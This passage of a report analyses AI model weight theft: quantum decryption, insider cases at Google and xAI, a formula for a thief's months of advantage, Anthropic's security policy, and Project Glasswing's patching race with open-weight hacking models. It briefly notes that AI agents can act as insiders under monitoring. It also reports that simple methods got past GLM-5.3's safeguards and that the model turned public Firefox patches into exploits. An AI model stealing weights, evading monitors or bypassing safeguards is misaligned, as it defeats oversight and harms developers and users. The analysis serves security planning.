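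Other parts of the change, such as replacing digital signatures, are more expensive. Signatures prove who sent a message or made a piece of software, and some sit in hardware that its owners can't update. Recording signatures now doesn't help a forger, who has to break them while other computers still accept the key, so developers can deal with key exchange first. Ryan warns that rushed changes to keys and settings can expose data through simple mistakes, and Soghoian fears outages if organisations skip their usual testing.

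Most of the benefit comes from the other data on a developer's links. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies upload contracts and plans. Membrey's examples of information that has to stay secret for ten years include a patient's history and a journalist's source, and people discuss both with AI models. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, and some AI companies now work for governments with such secrets. The links also carry passwords that still work years later if nobody changes them, and research messages about unpublished training methods, some of which may stay useful longer than any one model.

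A developer that needs post-quantum key exchange for this data can also use it for weight transfers at almost no extra cost. The key exchange does not stop a thief from copying the weights from a machine that has already decrypted them. That thief can use the weights without waiting for a quantum computer.

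## Theft by insiders and intruders

A thief who copies weights from inside a developer's systems usually gets them in readable form, because the machines that run a model need them that way. An insider or intruder can therefore use the model for most of the time it stays ahead of its competitors, while an eavesdropper with an encrypted recording must first decrypt it.

### Where the thief's time goes

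The thief's advantage is roughly

months of advantage = H − c − s

where H is the confidentiality horizon, c is the number of months from the end of training until the thief has a complete copy, and s is the number of months from then until the stolen model is running. For most models H is about ten months, the middle of the earlier estimate of nine to eleven.

An intruder may need months to gain access, but this adds to c only if the break-in continues after training ends. An intruder who is already in the network by then can wait for the finished file. Employees who work on the model don't need to break in, so this delay doesn't apply to them.

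Moving the file takes much less time. At one gigabit per second, a 1.5-terabyte file takes a little over three hours and a 12-terabyte file about 27 hours. A developer can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the smaller file would take 14 days and the larger one 111 days. The limit gives the developer time to notice a theft over the network, but it doesn't protect against copies that leave some other way.

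Setting up a stolen model can take weeks or months. A state with its own data centres can do much of this work before the theft, but a criminal group may only start looking for chips once it has the weights.

The table applies the formula to four invented thieves, assuming that the developer tests the model privately for three months before release.

| Thief | c | s | Months of advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
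| Insider who copies the file in the first week, with computers ready | 0.25 | 0.5 | About 9 |
| Insider who copies it in the first week but then has to find computers | 0.25 | 3 | About 7 |
| Intruder who copies it on release day | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Eavesdropper who decrypts a recording after five years | 60 | 0 | None |

Detection isn't in the formula because noticing a theft doesn't stop the thief from using the copy. Detection helps most while the file is still being transferred, when the developer can cut the connection. Afterwards, the developer can fix the weakness the thief used before it trains its next model, warn likely victims, and go to court if it knows who the thief is.

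A developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, said in a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that victims never detect most attacks by states. His evidence was that most of the targets in leaked NSA records never appear in public reports of attacks. But some victims may have noticed and kept quiet, so this is better evidence that attacks go unreported than that they go undetected.

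### Why insiders are hard to stop

An insider is anyone the developer has given legitimate access to its systems, including employees, executives, contractors, and the staff of cloud companies and other suppliers. Some insiders steal for money or to start their own companies. Others, known in security policies as state-compromised insiders, act for a government that has recruited, threatened or planted them.

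Most outer defences separate people who have permission from people who don't. A firewall or login check keeps strangers out but lets in engineers, who need access to do their work. Disk encryption protects the files on a lost laptop, but the laptop decrypts them for the employee who logs in.

In its *Complaint* (2025) against a former researcher, Elon Musk's company xAI lists background checks, security training, encrypted disks and compliance with two well-known security standards. It says the researcher's access was restricted and controlled, but also that he had access to components across all of its technology. He was one of its first 20 or so engineers, and a small company can hardly build a model without trusting people that much.

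Contractors can be harder to watch. Anthropic learned only from an outsider's tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies were using its models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The improper access had lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic contained the Mythos Preview access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

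Intruders often look for people and suppliers with weak security. Ladish gives the example of Chinese hackers who stole designs for the F-35 fighter by starting with less secure companies in its supply chain. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ took source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group got in by deceiving people and didn't need any previously unknown software flaws. Once an intruder controls an employee's account, the developer's systems treat the intruder as that employee.

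AI agents can be insiders too, as OpenAI's were in the 2026 incident. Anthropic now counts AI systems among the insiders it plans to monitor.

The risk of insider theft grows with the number of people who have access to the weights and the length of time the weights must stay secret. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing them in any year (an invented figure). With 20 such people, the chance of at least one theft is about 2% in one year and 18% in ten. With 200 people, it is about 18% in the first year.

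Requiring two people to approve every copy helps even more. If each of 20 people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning dishonest within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is about 0.02%, since 20 people form 190 pairs. The real benefit is smaller because a state that recruits one employee may recruit another, and an honest colleague may approve a request without checking it.

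The history of policy changes in Anthropic (2026) lists controls against weight theft that the company planned in October 2024: approval by more than one person, temporary access, research tools that don't expose the weights directly, and fake weights that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. Since few researchers need the weights file itself, such controls shouldn't slow most of them down much.

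### The Ding case

In the best-documented insider theft at an AI developer, a Google software engineer took designs and documents, not a model. Linwei Ding, who had joined the company in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

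Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He was still working at Google in December 2023, 19 months after he began copying.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and on 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He left the trade-secret counts in place.

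The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

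### The xAI case

xAI found its alleged theft much sooner. It accuses Xuechen Li, who helped develop its Grok models, of copying confidential files on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. The company noticed on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, demanded the files back the same day and sued Li on 28 August. It says that he admitted the copying in writing and in meetings with his lawyer present. Li has since denied wrongdoing.

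The lawsuit is about code and other confidential files, apparently not Grok's weights. A court hearing on 2 September dealt with the alleged theft of xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself.

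In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, which had offered Li a job. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed it permanently on 15 June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way in June, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

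### How much courts can do in ten months

The table measures both cases from the first alleged copying.

| Event | Ding | Li |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer discovers the copying | After as much as 22 months | 17 days |
| Criminal charges or lawsuit | 22 months | 34 days |
| Hearing on a restraining order | – | 39 days |
| Verdict | 44 months | None after nearly 11 months |
| Sentence | 52 months | – |

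If Ding had taken a leading model's weights in May 2022, the model would probably have lost its lead before prosecutors charged him. By the time of the verdict, DeepSeek-R1 had been free to download for a year. Even xAI's log review, 17 days after the copying, could have come too late to stop a theft of weights. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would have finished copying a 1.5-terabyte file three days before the review, but would still have had most of a 12-terabyte file left to copy.

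A court can act quickly against a known person within its reach. xAI got a hearing in less than six weeks. An order issued that quickly could still protect more than eight of a model's ten months, as long as the defendant had the only copy and obeyed. xAI alleges that Li changed the password to the account holding its files and later said he couldn't remember it. An order against a thief also won't recover weights already sent abroad.

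Whoever benefits from a theft is harder to hold responsible in court than the thief. Judge Lin considered it routine for employers to ask applicants about past work, so xAI couldn't prove its case against OpenAI just from the questions Li was asked. Holding a foreign government responsible is even harder, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no evidence of its link to the thief. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors usually prove such a link through messages, payments or a documented relationship.

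Governments can punish companies without winning such a case. In October 2026, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions came 53 months after he began copying, too late to protect a model.

The threat of prison may still discourage some employees from stealing, however slowly the courts work. Each of Ding's trade-secret counts carried up to ten years, but he was sentenced to less than one year in total. The threat also does little to deter someone who plans to leave the country under a government's protection. For weights, the law is mostly useful for deterring theft and recovering a copy that hasn't travelled far.

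### What Anthropic says it can resist

Because the courts are slow, protecting a model's weights for as long as they need to stay secret depends mainly on the developer. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such measures are voluntary. Anthropic's framework addresses insiders in some detail.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. For the more serious danger that a model could replace scarce weapons experts, it promises protections at least as strong.

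Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to protect against thieves who don't work for a state. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then revised it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The July 2026 plans go beyond ASL-3 in some ways, but they contain no firm promise to stop an employee who works for a foreign government.

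The industry recommendations are much stricter. Once models can replace a developer's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale. It also wants controls that would stop even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers from misusing a model. But it says it can't commit to these measures "unilaterally and unconditionally".

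The stated goal is that theft shouldn't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, including harm from groups that top-tier states support. Even SL4 may not meet that goal. Ladish argued in 2024 that only SL5 would stop the most capable states from stealing something they really wanted, and that most AI companies were then between SL2 and SL3.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic made some commitments conditional because it might fall behind if other companies didn't match them. This argument partly applies to weight security. If two companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can take the less protected one, so expensive security at the other reduces the overall risk only a little. The argument doesn't apply while one company is clearly ahead, because no other company has an equally dangerous model to steal.

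Anthropic makes a stronger promise for cases where it has, or is about to have, a model at the research-automation threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It says it will then delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the meantime, the company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. A continuous search could catch an insider much sooner than the 17 days xAI needed, perhaps while the file is still being transferred. The company also plans ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it doesn't yet know how to stop them.

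## Calculating what a month of secrecy is worth

Whoever pays for an AI model's security needs to know how much harm each extra month of secrecy prevents. A rough estimate is the number of months the thief has something others lack, multiplied by the extra harm the thief does each month. The simple model below is original and has not been tested against real thefts, so it is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for predicting damage.

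The number of months comes from the subtraction already used for insiders and intruders, with two changes. The result can't fall below zero, and L replaces the horizon H. L is the number of months from the end of training until this particular thief could get an equally good model without stealing it:

months of advantage = max(0, L − c − s)

As before, c is the month of the copy and s is the set-up time in months. For a thief who has to wait for an open-weight model, L = 8 is a reasonable round number for hacking ability, which is the measured lag of about six months plus two months for private testing.

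| Theft | c | s | Months of advantage if L = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy made soon after training | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Copy made shortly before a free equal appears | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded traffic, decrypted after six years | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Each month of delay shortens the thief's advantage by a month until none is left. A thief who needs a month to set up gains nothing from a copy made in month 7 or later, so against that thief, seven months of security is as good as permanent security.

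The formula doesn't include the developer's own next model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 80,000 Hours asked Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight security, whether stolen weights lose their value once a better model comes out. He thought this was relevant to competition between countries. But if someone can use a model to do something terrible, the developer having a better one a few months later doesn't help. The theft becomes less valuable when others can get the same ability without stealing.

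### How much harm in a month

Estimates of the harm vary far more than estimates of the lag. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted that publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion, according to *quick thoughts about mythos*. Even $200 billion comes to about $40 billion a month when spread over the roughly five months before an open-weight model could build complete exploits.

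Lambert argued in the autumn that an accidental release would have been more or less fine. He thought it would have led to more attacks, speeding up an existing trend, but would not have caused a disaster. At the end of October, after a run of serious software flaws, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he still largely held that view but was nervous about it. He gave no dollar figure, but his view implies a far smaller one than Greenblatt's. Both were discussing a public release, which would give everyone access at once. A single thief who kept the file private would presumably do less damage.

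The thief's savings are easier to estimate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that stealing weights saves the thief the cost of training an equal model. That cost falls about fourfold a year, or about 11% a month. If a model cost $200 million to train, the first month of delay reduces the thief's saving by $22 million, and by month 8 the saving is about $79 million. It then drops to nothing, because anyone can download an equal model. Brundage wants security good enough that stealing weights costs much more than recreating them. On these numbers, that gets easier every month because recreating them gets cheaper.

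The savings are a poor measure of harm to other people. That harm depends heavily on how many chips the thief has, because large-scale use of a model that needs a lot of computation for each answer can cost much more than training it did.

### Three kinds of thief

Different thieves also have different alternatives. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models an adversary with several ways to get a capability, including developing it, distilling it, buying access through a middleman and waiting for someone else's release. Whichever route finishes first determines when the adversary gets it. In the formula here, L is the earliest time that any route other than theft would finish.

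A state with a strong AI developer of its own has the shortest wait for an equal model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. China's leading developers publish many of their best models, so the Chinese government's wait is probably only a little shorter than everyone else's. Suppose a domestic developer finishes an equal model in month 6 and publishes it in month 8. If the state steals the American model in month 1 and needs a month to set it up, its advantage lasts four months, from month 2 to month 6.

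During those months, the state gains only the difference between the stolen model and its own. If its own model is already good enough for an attack, the theft adds nothing to that attack. Commey similarly argues that withholding a model takes no capability away from a state that already has an adequate substitute. But such a state also has the chips and staff to run many copies of the stolen model, and it could use those copies to speed up its own AI research, which might make each month matter much more.

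A state without a strong developer has to wait for an open-weight model, so L stays at 8. It is also likely to be short of chips. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee uses Russia as an example of a country that couldn't compete with OpenAI on price if it sold access to a stolen model. If the state needs two months to find enough computers, a theft in month 1 gives it five months of advantage. That is a month more than the state with the better developer gets, but with fewer copies running.

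Such a state might also buy the weights from another thief. Banerjee suggests a buyer might pay $100 million or more, then doubts it because open-weight models are only a few months behind. He sees more value in an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research.

For many criminals, L is already zero, because free models can do much of the work of writing convincing fraudulent emails or exploiting known flaws. R Street's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open-weight models to get results comparable to some of Mythos's discoveries. An attack with a free model can also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal can also pay for a closed model under a false name, as the distillers did.

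Paid access doesn't help with requests that the developer's filters block, such as advanced exploit writing. A group that wants this ability has to steal the weights or wait until month 8. If it steals them in month 1 and then needs three months to find chips and staff, its advantage lasts four months.

The table multiplies these months by invented harm rates, where one unit is the harm a single criminal group would do in a month with an ability it couldn't otherwise get. It assumes that every thief copies the weights in month 1.

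| Thief | L | s | Months of advantage | Harm per month | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State with a strong developer | 6 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| State without one | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Criminal group that needs a blocked ability | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Criminal group that needs only what free models can do | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A month of secrecy is worth ten units against the first state and five against the second. It is worth nothing if the theft happens after month 5 for the first or month 6 for the second. The ranking of the two states depends on how much extra harm each is assumed to do a month. If the first did only six units, its total would be 24, slightly below the second's 25. Nobody has good data to settle this. Commey lists six quantities that researchers would need to measure, including how long sophisticated actors take to find a substitute.

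The totals also assume that thieves keep the file to themselves. If the criminal group posted it online and 49 similar groups used it for the same four months, the total would rise from 4 to 200. Banerjee thinks an activist who believes in open models might publish stolen weights, but a state probably wouldn't, because being caught would damage its diplomatic relations. The developer could recognise its own model, for instance by having trained it to respond unusually to a secret phrase.

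### Time for defenders to prepare

The formula so far leaves out what happens after the thief's advantage ends. The free model that ends it gives the same ability to everyone, including people who would never have stolen anything. Whether keeping the weights secret did any good then depends on how defenders used the time.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this waiting time an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a dangerous ability, and ends when the ability is widely available. Toner was arguing against a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so governments would have to control ever more people and computers, with less and less success. She favoured a limited delay and a large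 effort to prepare during it.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues proposed a forerunner of this idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They suggested reducing the harm an AI ability causes without limiting the ability or its spread. For example, a hospital that has patched its software is in less danger from a hacking model, however many people have downloaded the model.

Suppose the buffer is six months and defenders start work on the first day. If the fixes take three months, defenders finish three months before the ability becomes freely available. If the fixes take 60 months, only a tenth of the work is done by then, and attackers have 54 months to exploit whatever is still unfixed.

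The difference is clearer as a probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disastrous attack in each month that the ability is freely available and defences are unfinished.

- With three-month fixes and no buffer, the chance of at least one such attack is 14%. A six-month buffer cuts it to zero.
- With 60-month fixes and no buffer, the chance is 95%. A six-month buffer cuts it to 94%.

The result depends on how likely an attack is. At 1% a month, the buffer cuts the chance from 3% to zero in the first case and from 45% to 42% in the second, so it prevents about as much harm in both. Delay is worth having against a rare attack even when defences are slow, but most of the danger then remains, and only faster defences would remove it.

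Software is usually closer to the first case. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*) think the defenders of important software may have needed only a few weeks of early access to find and patch flaws. Biological defences take much longer, because a country has to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Some computer problems are also slow to fix. Flawed chips can stay in use for decades, and Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* finds that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

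Commey gives a formula for uncertain timing. Let fixes arrive at a rate of μ a year and let an adversary find its own way to the ability at a rate of λ a year. The chance that the fix arrives before both the adversary and the end of a buffer of τ years is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the fix beats the adversary, and the second is the chance that either of them arrives before the buffer ends. If a fix takes three months on average, μ = 4 per year. If the adversary needs a year on average, λ = 1 per year, close to the value Commey uses as an illustration. With those rates and a six-month buffer, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.92, or about 73%.

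| Average time to a fix | Six-month buffer | Six-month buffer, no early adversary | Twelve-month buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 73% | 86% | 79% |
| 12 months | 32% | 39% | 43% |
| 60 months | 8% | 10% | 12% |

If theft is the adversary's only early route, the third column shows what perfect weight security would achieve. Stopping the theft helps more than doubling the buffer for quick fixes, but less for fixes that take about a year. Neither makes much difference for five-year fixes. The formula covers one typical fix and leaves out faulty patches, so real defenders would probably do somewhat worse.

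Theft can also cut the buffer short without the defenders knowing. Suppose fixes take three months and a thief has the stolen model running in month 2. If defenders start as soon as training ends, they finish in month 3 and the thief has one month to attack. If the developer tells nobody about the new ability until month 3, defenders finish in month 6 and the thief has four months to attack, the same increase that losing three months of secrecy would cause.

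Toner points out that better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, by starting it earlier. If defenders learn from tests six months sooner that a dangerous ability is coming, they gain as much time as they would from six more months of secrecy, and they keep that time even if someone steals the weights. She thought the buffer had already begun in 2025 for AI that could help a novice make a known pathogen.

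Defenders can also waste the time that secrecy gives them. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare this danger to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. China's vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA ones, too few old people took them, and many people died when the policy ended. Hospitals and water utilities could be similarly unprepared when secrecy ends, since many lack the money and staff to install the fixes they are offered.

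### Where the model goes wrong

The formula counts every month of advantage equally, but the stolen model's lead shrinks as free models improve. Suppose free models catch up at a steady pace and the harm in each month is proportional to the remaining lead. With L = 8, a thief who starts using the model in month 2 has a lead that falls from six months to zero. It averages three months over that six-month period, which gives 18 units of harm. A thief who starts in month 7 has an average lead of half a month for one month, which gives 0.5 units. The early theft is therefore 36 times as harmful as the late one, compared with six times under the simple formula.

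On this assumption, the first weeks of secrecy are worth the most. Delaying the start from month 2 to month 3 prevents 5.5 units of harm, while delaying it from month 6 to month 7 prevents only 1.5. Commey also assumes that a large gap in capability does disproportionate damage. The pattern could differ if a thief takes months to learn to use the model well, since most of the harm would then come late.

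A thief could cause a catastrophe even in a short window. If a thief has a 1% chance each month of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is about $59 billion over six months and still $10 billion over one. A thief who spends the set-up time choosing targets might also attack on the first day the model works. Delaying the theft from month 1 to month 6 would then cut the thief's advantage from six months to one but might not reduce the risk at all. Spies can also gain long-term benefits from a short window by using the model for a month to break into networks and leave themselves hidden access for years.

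L is uncertain because the hacking lag alone ranged from four to seven months depending on the type of task, and tests can miss differences that matter in real work. An error in L matters most for late thefts. If the true L is 11 months rather than 8, the early theft's advantage grows by half, from six months to nine, while the late theft's quadruples, from one month to four.

Uncertainty about L also makes late thefts worse than they look. If L is equally likely to be 5 or 11 months, its average is still 8, but a copy made in month 6 and used in month 7 gives an advantage of either zero or four months. The average advantage is two months, twice what the formula gives for L = 8. A developer that relaxes its security in month 7 because the average model has lost its lead by then is assuming that its own model's lead lasts no longer than average.

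L can also turn out shorter than expected. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking. Stolen weights would then be less valuable, but the world would be more dangerous because defenders would lose the rest of their buffer.

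## What five months of restricted access bought in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company didn't put it on sale because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing it. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had anything comparable. They had a little under five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills, at the end of August.

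### What the defenders found and fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes part of the increase to better ways of steering the models and filtering their output.

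Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data fishy and objected that the company expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since publicly describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But without the details, outsiders can't check the 10,000 figure, the largest in the programme.

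Progress is easier to follow on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

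Anthropic gave some reasons for the low number. Many reports were only weeks old, and by convention maintainers get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so the company probably undercounted the patches. But it accepted that a shortage of people was much of the problem. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

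Later counts cover flaws of every severity and all of Anthropic's models, so they can't be compared with the 75 out of 530. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the comparable figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the August count.

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
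| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| About the end of August | – | 421 | – |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 100 a month throughout, while Anthropic reported about 650 a month. At that patching rate, the backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of the backlog will turn out not to need a patch, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. Anthropic also removed many duplicates before the November count (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

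Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, found other problems in the records. Anthropic's detailed list contained only 202 fixes, though its headline count was 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The early totals of serious flaws are therefore probably too high, though he still considers AI very valuable for finding them.

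### How soon an open model caught up

Open-weight models caught up faster than people expected. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, and predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first such open-weight model arrived in less than three months. It came from only one developer, so the forecast could still turn out right. In April, Lambert had expected a delay of 6 to 18 months, according to Interconnects. He was counting from when a closed developer first has an ability internally, so the low end of his range may have been about right.

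GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, ten weeks after the Mythos announcement. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies found it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. But in the government tests it performed more like the closed models of February, and it was much weaker at turning flaws into exploits.

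Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments and judged it capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, while selected security partners tried it. Maintainers take about two weeks to patch one serious flaw, so the delay can't have helped defenders much. The testing didn't produce strong safeguards either. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time.

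Whether GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview depends on the measure. Anthropic's researchers say that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold "by all measures". Z.ai's own scores, as reposted by Tabbit, are more mixed. They compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the later and presumably stronger version:

- On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.
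- On ExploitBench, which tests whether it can exploit them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%.

GLM-5.3's gap to Mythos 5 suggests that it was better at finding flaws than at using them, though this doesn't prove a gap to Mythos Preview. Even its ability to find flaws looks weaker in a test by the security vendor Semgrep, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, which put it at about the level of Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial model.

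On 16 October, Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months, which goes back to between mid-March and mid-April. Most of that period was before the Mythos announcement, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was slightly weaker than Mythos.

So GLM-5.3 could probably build complete exploits unaided, the ability that had made Anthropic hold Mythos Preview back, but somewhat less well than Mythos Preview could. If that shortfall matters, the lag was longer than five months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost seven months after the Mythos announcement, and early test results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

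### Firefox and the patch gap

A fix doesn't protect users until it reaches them. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a fix before Mozilla ships it and work out what was wrong. Security specialists call this interval the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take rare skill and a lot of time.

In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. The model was given only what an outsider would have known on the day each version came out, and had up to 48 hours to work. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Its fastest success took 12 hours. In the test, visiting a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer. Neither Z.ai nor any other company that hosted the model blocked the work.

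An attacker starting from nothing would have paid more than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including the realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed, though they don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The successful attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

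Anthropic had run a similar test on its own model, Mythos Preview, months earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The two results don't show that GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits, because Anthropic counted individual patches while Epoch counted whole releases, which usually contain several. The tests also had different goals.

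The result casts some doubt on the value of a head start, because Mozilla was about as well prepared as any defender. It had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed hundreds of flaws with it, and now ships an update every week. Yet every published fix gave an attacker with GLM-5.3 a clue to a flaw in the version people were still using. Projects like Glasswing produce many more fixes and therefore more clues. They do the most good when defenders keep the fixes private until they can ship them, as the Epoch researchers recommend. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

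### The disclosures of October

In the same month, the public learned of an unusual number of serious flaws at once, some of them more than ten years old. The worst were two in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. An attacker could use them to take over a website's server without a password. Developers released patches on 21 October, and the FBI advised operators to take their sites offline if they couldn't update immediately. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes interruptions to government websites in several countries.

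OpenAI had led a group that spent two months preparing the repair, and said that AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did. Those two months began around when GLM-5.3 came out, and for most of that time anyone could download a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview. It is mildly reassuring that no attacker is known to have found the flaws first, though an attacker who did would have kept quiet.

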